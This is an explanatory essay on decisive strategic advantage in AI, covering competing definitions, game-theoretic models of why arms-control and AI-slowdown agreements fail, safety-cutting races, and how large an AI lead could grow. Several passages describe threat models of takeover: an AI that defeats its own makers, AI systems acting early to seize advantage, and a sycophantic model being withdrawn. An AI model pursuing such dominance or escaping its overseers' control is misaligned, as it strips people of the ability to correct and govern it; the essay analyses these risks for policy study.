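# Decisive Strategic Advantage and the Breakdown of Cooperation Between AI Powers

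## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what kind of cooperation does it threaten?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over all rivals so large that its holder could dominate the world, and no rival could stop or punish it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He wrote that a project has a DSA when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

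The term has since moved from philosophy into arguments about national security, where experts dispute whether AI could give anyone a DSA. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first, called the dominance doctrine, centres on a DSA. Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to neutralise everyone else's defences easily and then hold that position. The second camp expects people to lose control of such AI. The third expects AI to take over much work without giving anyone a DSA.

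The dispute matters for cooperation because powerful actors often keep their agreements to avoid retaliation from the others. An actor with a DSA would no longer have to worry about that.

### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom asks separately whether one project will get far enough ahead to have a DSA, and whether it will then use the advantage to suppress its competitors and form what he calls a singleton.

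*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that outsiders found it in their interest to join. All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. A singleton can therefore arise by agreement without anyone having held a DSA, and an actor can hold a DSA without using it to form a singleton.

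The usual example of an unused decisive strategic advantage is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's summary of Bostrom's chapter, recounts that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued at times for attacking the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other side could outvote him. Some in the American military still advocated preventive war into the 1950s, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

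The United States may not have had a DSA to decline. Bostrom says only that it may have had one, or may have been in a position to get one. A commenter in the online reading group that Katja Grace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7* pointed out that the Soviet Union had already lost a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Losing a few more cities might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but it shows how easily people can mistake a frightening weapon for a decisive one.

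### What later writers add

The phrase "complete world domination" does not specify how long the domination must last, or whether an advantage counts if its holder would never act on it. Later definitions differ on both points.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They take the wording from a forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not deliver a DSA. Under this definition, an actor that won on the battlefield but lost the economic contest would not have a DSA, nor would one whose advantage was temporary. Patell and Guest add that the holder must reduce the harm it expects from a counter-attack to below the level it would find unacceptably disastrous.

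*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of superiority. Subnuclear dominance is overwhelming superiority in everything short of nuclear war, while a strategic monopoly also upends nuclear deterrence. A state with subnuclear dominance might win any conventional battle and shut down a rival's networks at will, but it could not safely demand the rival's surrender while the rival could still launch nuclear missiles. Only a strategic monopoly is therefore a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent.

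Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a definition that can be tested against particular weapons and plans. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own. The definition doesn't require conquest because, he argues, an actor that can halt its rivals' progress and keep advancing will come to dominate them in time. Because it does require political will, the same weapon could give one actor a DSA but not another. A bioweapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few could be a DSA for a terrorist group content with that result, but not for a democracy, because no democracy would use it.

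The four definitions treat the American nuclear monopoly differently. Bostrom's doesn't settle whether it was a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest's probably excludes it because the monopoly ended within four years, though an American attack might have prolonged it. On Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scale, the doubt is whether the United States had enough bombs to dominate, since it had no nuclear retaliation to fear at first. Pimpale's definition excludes the monopoly because there was too little political will to use it, if Eisenhower's reaction is a fair guide.

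Including will in the definition makes sense when asking which weapons a given government might actually use. But rivals deciding whether to keep cooperating worry about ability, because they cannot see a government's will directly and the next government's may differ. For questions about cooperation, DSA is therefore more usefully defined as a superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others and stay dominant, whether or not it chooses to.

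### What falls short of a DSA

A decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead of its rivals an actor is. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that there is no level of AI capability at which a country automatically wins by arriving a week early. If Chinese systems always remained nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its standing, however good the American ones became.

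A large lead in capability may not give any single actor a strategic advantage. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together outperform all of humanity. If thousands of companies and governments each run copies for their own purposes, the program has no strategic advantage, because its copies are not acting as a unit. Most technologies have spread to many separate users in this way.

Market dominance is weaker still, because a company could supply most of the world's AI and remain subject to the courts, tax authorities and police of the country where its computers are located. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's assets without serious repercussions.

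Military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, but it can still fall well short of one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner concedes that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but he believes that superintelligence would be different in kind, and decisive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, replies in effect that nuclear weapons would still keep even technologically superior states from imposing their will on weaker ones. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5 per cent could still do vast damage to the United States.

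A decisive strategic advantage is the power to rule, which takes more than the power to cause a catastrophe. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, coined the term "major strategic advantage" for capabilities that could inflict serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI system could have a major strategic advantage and still be destroyed a week later. This lower threshold may well matter more for safety, but the higher one matters more for the argument about cooperation, because an actor that others can destroy still has a reason to keep its bargains.

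### How punishment holds an agreement together

Suppose four families fish the same lake. They have agreed to catch ten crates a week each, which leaves enough fish to breed. Any family could catch fifteen and sell the extra, but it holds back because it expects the other three to notice, start catching fifteen themselves, and leave the lake nearly empty by autumn. As long as each family would lose more from that than it would gain from the extra crates, no family can do better by changing only its own behavior, which is what game theorists mean by an equilibrium.

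General overfishing is also an equilibrium, because if the other three families are already landing fifteen crates, the fourth only loses by sticking to ten. The threat of punishment makes the better arrangement possible, in which all four stick to ten, but doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

Now suppose one family builds a large private pond, stocks it, and no longer needs the lake. The others can still threaten to overfish, but that would no longer hurt this family, so it may as well take what it can from the lake this season. The family has become immune to the one punishment that kept the agreement in place, even though it doesn't rule the village. An actor with a DSA has this immunity too, but an actor can be immune in some respect without having a DSA, and the agreement may still fail.

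Nuclear deterrence works on the same principle with far higher stakes. To deter is to discourage an act by threatening harm in response. Two nuclear powers deter each other when both have a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates this condition, known as mutual assured destruction, from the late 1950s. To escape it, an attacker would have to destroy nearly every submarine, silo and mobile launcher before the other side could fire, and then intercept the missiles launched by any that survived.

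In his earlier essay, Pimpale sets out the assumptions behind the threat of retaliation, which fails as a deterrent if any one of them is false. The victim's leaders must be alive and willing to order retaliation. Enough weapons must survive to carry it out. The retaliation must also do harm that the attacker cares about, which it might not if the attacker had very good missile defences or was a dictator indifferent to his own population. Similarly, in the lake example, the other families must be willing and able to overfish, and their overfishing must matter to the culprit.

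Deterrence is different from a balance of power, which is a distribution of capabilities in which no actor or likely coalition can dominate the rest. The two often go together, but a country with a tenth of its rival's economy can deter that rival with a few well-hidden nuclear-armed submarines, even if it cannot match the rival in any other respect. Losing economic or conventional parity would therefore not by itself end cooperation between nuclear powers, though it would remove one reason for them to cooperate.

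A DSA threatens cooperation in which a party could gain by breaking the arrangement but refrains because of how the others would respond. Arms-control treaties and mutual restraint in a crisis are examples, and an agreement to slow down an AI race would be another. Much other cooperation doesn't depend on punishment. Drivers keep to the same side of the road because switching could kill them, however powerful they are, and allies may share technology out of trust or common values.

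### The thesis and its two versions

The thesis examined here is that cooperation among many actors can be stable unless one of them can escape punishment by all the others together. An actor that could defeat any single rival might still fear a coalition of them, in which case the condition for breakdown isn't met.

Actors other than states could also hold a DSA. A coalition could hold one jointly. Pimpale's example is an international AI project that could punish any country that defects, which would give the advantage to the project's collective leadership. He also considers a laboratory with a secret swarm of drones, a military coup whose leaders control the decisive system for a few days, and a rogue employee who has access for a few hours. Companies and governments can be hard to tell apart from outside. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the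 work of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. AI systems might also be actors if they pursued their own goals and could act on them.

The thesis comes in two versions. In the first, someone actually acquires a DSA, and the others' threats stop working. Whether this can happen depends mostly on how fast a lead in AI technology could grow and whether it could defeat nuclear retaliation.

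In the second, nobody has a DSA yet, but some actors expect that somebody will. Patell and Guest think foreign governments might fear "trampling", in which the United States uses AI to end their existence as independent states, and might start a war to prevent it. This fear could lead to war even if a DSA was never technically possible. Pimpale thinks a DSA is possible, and expects belief in it to change policy before anyone has built the weapons, with governments enlarging their arsenals and giving themselves less time to decide whether to launch. Sotala describes a similar pressure on AI systems. If two systems could each win by preparing for long enough, each has a reason to act early, despite poor odds, in case the other acts first.

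Proof that a DSA is impossible would rule out the first version, but the second would remain until the rivals believed the proof. An actor might also acquire a real DSA that nobody expected, since Pimpale points out that some capabilities work only while they stay secret. Everyone else would then go on honouring agreements that were no longer effective.

The second version requires less of the technology, but it depends heavily on what rivals believe. Patell and Guest note that an adversary might doubt that a DSA is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to dominate others. The adversary might also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs makes waiting look safer than a war that could turn nuclear.

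## Why would one actor's dominance break cooperation?

The prospect of one actor dominating the rest can undermine an agreement in several ways. The leading actor may gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. An actor that is falling behind may attack while it still has a chance. When nobody is clearly ahead, everyone has a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. Game theorists have models for each case. The worked examples below use made-up payoffs to illustrate how the models behave, not to estimate what any real government stands to gain.

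### The leader's temptation

Suppose two countries have agreed to hold back on developing advanced AI, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. If both hold back, each gets 3 that year. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single year a country does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

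Repetition can make the agreement hold, because a country that cheats this year faces a rival that races every year afterwards. How strongly this deters cheating depends on the country's patience, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. With δ = 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. The current year then has a tenth of the weight in a country's calculation, and all later years together have nine tenths. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth a weighted average of 3 a year. Cheating pays 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, for a weighted average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so neither country cheats.

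Write T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of cooperating (3) and P for the punishment payoff (1). Cooperation holds if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

which here means a δ of at least 0.5.

All of this assumes that the punishment will arrive. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, so the others must still be in a position to respond later. Now suppose that cheating brings a probability q of lasting dominance, after which the other country can't punish anyone. Dominance is worth D = 10 a year, more than ordinary cheating, because the winner can take things that the agreement never covered. If the attempt fails, the usual punishment follows. Cooperation now requires

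R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qD + (1 − q)P]

With these numbers the right-hand side is 1.4 + 8.1q, which exceeds 3 once q is above about 0.2. A one-in-five chance of permanently escaping punishment is therefore enough to end an agreement that had looked quite safe. A chance that high is a defeating condition, which is a condition that stops cooperation from being an equilibrium as soon as it holds or the parties expect it to hold.

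Patience does little to protect this agreement, although it protects ordinary ones. Countries that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would still cheat once q passed 0.22. If dominance is certain to follow cheating (q = 1) and is worth at least as much as cooperation, the agreement fails however patient the countries are. When D is 10, a patient leader gains more from cheating than an impatient one because it gives more weight to the years of dominance.

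The result is sensitive to what dominance is worth and how long it lasts. A country that lives by trade, or that would find governing a hostile world expensive, might put D below R. And a leader might expect its rivals to recover, after which the punishment would resume. With δ still at 0.9:

| What successful cheating brings | Chance of success at which cooperation fails |
|---|---|
| Permanent dominance worth 10 a year | About 20% |
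| Dominance worth 10 a year, lasting five years on average | About 55% |
| Dominance worth 10 a year, lasting two years on average | Cooperation holds even if success is certain |
| Permanent dominance worth 2 a year | Cooperation holds even if success is certain |

A DSA lasts by definition, so the middle rows describe advantages that fall short of one. But a leader acts on its own forecast of how long its advantage will last, and one that expects to be overtaken in two years has much less reason to cheat than one that expects to rule permanently.

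The agreement can also fail long before either country can dominate. Suppose both countries know that q will pass the threshold in year ten. Each expects the other to cheat in year ten regardless, so the threat of punishment in year ten no longer deters cheating in year nine. Both therefore cheat in year nine, which removes the deterrent in year eight, and so on back to the present. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, state the general result that rivals who repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times defect in every round, while sufficiently patient rivals can cooperate if the end date is unknown. Uncertainty about when dominance will become possible may therefore help hold agreements together.

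### The follower's fear

A country that is falling behind may believe that the leader means well but have no way to enforce a bargain once the leader is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. James Fearon and Robert Powell developed the standard theory. Patell and Guest treat Powell's account as the canonical example of how a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when neither side is hiding anything.

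Suppose a leader and a follower divide something worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. War would give the winner all of it forever. The follower has a 50% chance of winning today, and war would reduce each side's payoff by the equivalent of 0.3 a year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year to the follower.

Peace can still be the better choice for the follower even if it will have no chance of winning a war from next year on. The leader could hand over the whole prize this year, which contributes 0.1 to the follower's average when δ is 0.9. From next year the leader would win any war but still lose 0.3 by fighting, so it could rationally concede up to 0.3 a year to avoid one. Peace is therefore worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to the follower, which is more than 0.2.

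If the leader's advantage also means that war would do it no harm, it no longer has any reason to make concessions. The follower can expect 0.1 from peace and 0.2 from fighting immediately, so it fights. A DSA undermines cooperation by removing both the follower's chance of winning and the leader's reason to compromise.

In general, let p be the follower's present chance of winning, Δ the expected fall in that chance, c_F the follower's cost of fighting now and c_L the leader's cost of fighting later. Peace fails when

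δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + c_F + δc_L

This is a special case of Powell's broader result that war follows when the amount the follower could secure by fighting now, plus the discounted amount the leader could secure by fighting later, exceeds the total to be divided. With both costs at 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.62, and no possible fall in the follower's chances is large enough to cause war. With c_L at zero, a fall of about 0.39 is enough.

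The formula favors peace because it assumes that the stronger leader will concede as much as it rationally could. If the leader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and keeps whatever a war would have wasted, an expected fall of only about 0.09 is enough to make the follower fight. A commitment problem can therefore break the peace well before anyone has a DSA, but a DSA removes the possibility of generous terms.

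How fast the follower's chance of winning falls matters as much as how far it falls. In this example, the follower would accept losing its whole chance at 0.05 a year for ten years, even against a leader who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, because the leader can offer enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. If the same decline happened all at once, the leader couldn't offer enough, because it would have only one year's prize to offer before it became too strong for anyone to trust its promises.

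The damage from fighting now, however, gives the follower a reason to keep the peace. If that damage would exceed 0.4, the follower won't fight even when it expects to lose everything. This is a weak form of cooperation, because the follower submits only to avoid a more harmful war, and the leader can still break its agreements later.

A follower might fight without being certain, or right, about what is coming. Suppose it thinks there is some chance of a DSA that the leader would use, and otherwise expects nothing to change. If each side's cost of war is 0.3, but a DSA would reduce the leader's to zero, the follower fights when it puts that chance above 86 per cent if it expects generous terms, or above 44 per cent if it expects harsh ones. Those thresholds are fairly high. A government might think it 70 per cent likely that a DSA is possible, 70 per cent likely that the leader would get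 one if so, and 70 per cent likely that the leader would then use it against others, which gives a combined chance of only 34 per cent. Reassurance about any one of these lowers the combined chance, so a promise of restraint could help even if it isn't wholly convincing.

Fearon doubts that AI will create a commitment problem this severe between nuclear powers. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to make a country invulnerable to nuclear attack. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country that cares more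 about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. If he is right, nuclear weapons keep c_L in the model well above zero however good the leader's AI becomes, and peace between nuclear powers should survive a very large AI lead, at least among governments that agree with him.

### The race

This section has so far assumed that one country is clearly ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers a race in which several teams still have a chance of building the first powerful AI. It assumes that this AI will transform the world, so each team wants to finish first and will cut safety precautions to do so. More teams and greater hostility between them can each make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

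A two-team example shows how hostility does this. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will work without catastrophe. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the higher ability minus safety level. If the winner's AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If it causes a catastrophe, both get 0.

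Suppose the better team is ahead by 0.2 in ability and both teams know it. If the better team chooses safety level s, the probability that its win avoids catastrophe, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − 0.2 is more than s(1 − e), the value to the weaker team of letting the better team win, where e is how bad the weaker team considers defeat relative to catastrophe. The better team can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.2/e without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. If the weaker team considers defeat as bad as catastrophe (e = 1), the better team cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If e is 0.4, the risk is 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the better team can be completely safe.

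A longer lead also lets the leader take more care over safety, while a close race tempts both sides to be careless. This is one reason people give for wanting their own side far ahead. But in the commitment problem, a longer lead frightens the follower and tempts it to fight.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies trade safety for speed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observes in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. By 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that more practised testing explains part of the change but doubts that it explains all of it, because companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about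 or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was so sycophantic. Ordinary commercial rivalry could produce the same behaviour, though, so none of this shows that anyone was racing for dominance.

### Does it make sense to race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

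If one state seemed about to win the race to superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories. The state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing it. It could try to keep the project secret, but the buildings and power supplies would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could still win. The race would then be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

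A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI that could defeat every military on Earth could also defeat its makers. The AI would probably have to improve very quickly to gain a decisive lead before others caught up, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the makers did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreigners. If that country were the United States, they could end democracy there, even if the project was meant to protect it from China.

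If these dangers are serious enough, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give each state enough confidence to hold back.

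Most of the disagreement is about the 2, the payoff for racing alone. If racing alone brought a safe and permanent DSA worth 12, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma again and no amount of trust would help. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for a low figure by listing the dangers, but it doesn't quantify them, and it takes no position on how likely loss of control is. Its conclusion also concerns mutual restraint, so it doesn't follow that a state should hold back when its rival won't. In one of the paper's examples, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its AI at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't at 20 per cent. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they would build superintelligence themselves.

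Abraham and colleagues make the dependence on risk explicit. In their model two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline speed and accelerating. The first to build it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

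(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. For instance, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4, so mutual restraint is stable only if both countries think the shared cost is greater than that. If the winner could take everything (A = 20, B = 0), the cost would have to exceed 6. The prospect of a DSA makes restraint harder by widening the gap between winning and losing, and only a correspondingly greater danger can offset it.

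In either version, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. The rival has already exposed everyone to the danger, so going slowly gives up the prize without making anyone safer.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country benefits from ordinary AI progress. An agreement to go slowly, with permanent acceleration as the penalty for cheating, can survive if AGI is unlikely in any given round and slow progress benefits both countries more than mutual racing. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, the penalty deters less, because the game may end before the cheat suffers from it. In this model, an agreement reached when AGI seemed distant could fail once AGI seemed close, even if neither country's goals had changed.

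### Fear of losing

*Nuclear fallacy*, an opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, describes the United States and China as trapped in a "suicide region". It argues that both know the technology is dangerous, but each fears the other's victory more, so both will race even if the probability of catastrophe is high.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, reaches a different conclusion with a simple calculation. It assigns a value of 1 to winning safely and −9 to catastrophe. If one country holds back, the other can expect to gain from building superintelligence only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Above that, neither country wants to build if the other won't. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect this result, because a country that knows its rival is holding back isn't at risk of losing to it.

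But the fear of losing affects how much trust the countries need. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, the figure rises to 80 per cent. Stable restraint is possible in both cases, as the post claims. In the second, however, a small doubt about the rival is enough to start the race, which is roughly what the Lowy Institute fears. Better inspections would help in a race of this kind, but not in a true prisoner's dilemma, where a country wants to build even when it is certain that its rival isn't building.

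The United States and China can also sabotage or attack each other as they race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Root (2026) models their rivalry as a series of increasingly complicated games. The simplest is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds the possibility of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition strengthens the incentives to compete. He finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading, but only after he includes accumulating risks, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

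Repetition is the textbook way out of a prisoner's dilemma, so it is surprising that it makes matters worse here. One possible explanation is a breakthrough that ends the game, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Root, Katzke and Futerman, and Abraham and colleagues all find that a shared danger can restore cooperation. These findings are not strongly independent, because each assumes a danger that hurts both sides and that restraint would reduce. The models can't show whether governments believe in such a danger.

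### Who decides, and what they know

All these models treat a country as one person with one set of preferences, but the people who decide whether to race may gain or lose different things from their fellow citizens. Fearon remarks that if AGI could do anything, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The officials and executives who expected to control it might not share that worry. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested a more personal motive, which is that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual decision-maker live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The people running a race could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if their two populations faced a trust dilemma.

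The models of racing also assume that both sides agree about the risks. In the example with a 10 per cent threshold, suppose one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 20. The less worried government wants to build regardless of what the other does. The more worried one would prefer that neither build, but if it expects its rival to build, its best response is to race too, so the less worried government effectively decides for both. An agreement therefore requires both governments to be worried and each to know that the other is.

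Sources disagree about whether rivals are safer when they know more about each other. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume argues that uncertainty about capabilities and intentions makes the period before AGI dangerous, and that fast but visible progress would be more stable than slow progress in secret. In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, however, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how its capabilities compare with its rivals' can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win.

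Both effects could be real. Visibility helps when a country is about to attack because it has overestimated its rival. It also helps in a trust dilemma, because each side can see that the other is keeping its word. It doesn't help when a follower has correctly seen that the leader will soon be too strong to bargain with, and the follower may even learn from it how long it has left to act.

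## Could an AI lead grow large enough to be decisive?

The leader's temptation and the follower's fear both depend on how far ahead one AI project could get. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the frontrunner's lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the frontrunner's current capability. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before any other starts, and could then have a DSA. If it lasts years or decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of some months could produce either outcome.

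Past technology races give a rough idea of how long leads last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched its own. Either lead would outlast a takeoff of a few weeks, but a four-month lead would matter little in a ten-year takeoff.

### From months to multiples

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months, and the follower travels the same path L months behind. The leader's capability is then always greater by a factor of

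2^(L/d)

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Gap with a four-month lead | Gap with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Some researchers take the bottom row seriously. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), draws on an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that recent progress in AI software has had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. In their scenarios, AI that could do AI research by itself would shorten the doubling time to one or two months.

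Eth and Davidson count doublings of effective compute, a measure that treats better software as if it were extra hardware. A 16-fold gap in effective compute means that the follower, using its present methods, would need 16 times its present hardware to train an equally good model. It doesn't mean that the leader's model solves 16 times as many problems, or that the leader's army is 16 times as strong. The leader's model might be only slightly better at planning a campaign, yet find a flaw in the follower's military networks that the follower's own model can't find. That one flaw could matter more than the model's average improvement across tasks.

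The lead in months also determines how long only the leader has a new capability. Sytsma gives construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A leader four months ahead could use a new method of cyberattack before its rival had it, but if the leader had to build factories first, the rival's AI would have caught up long before they opened. A short lead is therefore more dangerous if the leader can win with software alone.

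The formula also assumes that the lead stays the same length when progress speeds up. Whether it does depends on who speeds up and when. Suppose two projects are four months apart and capability doubles every four months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. Each project speeds up to one doubling a month when its own AI becomes good enough to do the research. The leader gets there first and doubles its capability four times while the follower doubles once. By the time the follower speeds up, the gap is 16-fold.

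Suppose instead that both speed up on the same day because anyone can buy the AI that does the research. The gap remains a factor of 2, but the follower can now close it in one month instead of four. A short takeoff therefore favours the leader only if the leader can keep the cause of the acceleration to itself, at least for a while.

### Hoarding and trade

In Grace's reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a DSA, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. The group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too demanding, because a project wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could take control of the right fraction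 of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

Budgets have grown a great deal since that 2014 discussion. Sytsma puts global spending on cloud infrastructure at about $410 billion a year in late 2025. By the same reasoning, a project with $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold rise in productivity to match what the billion-dollar team would achieve with a 10,000-fold rise. A hundredfold rise is still very large, but size is now a weaker objection than it was.

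*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) is the fullest attempt to show that slow progress could also produce a winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thinks there is a more than 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a DSA.

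He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had that margin over all the countries of 1910 combined. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough if the world changes ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months if it changes a hundred times as fast.

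Kokotajlo calls this an argument by analogy and says that he is no historian. Some of the analogies are contestable. Members of Grace's reading group offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as cases in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. Others answered that the Spaniards also brought diseases and recruited large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo fairly replied that an AI could find allies in the same way, but then superior technology is only part of the explanation. Naval history also fits his argument poorly. HMS *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete in 1906, including Britain's own, but countries with good shipyards switched to building similar ships, and Germany launched its first two years later.

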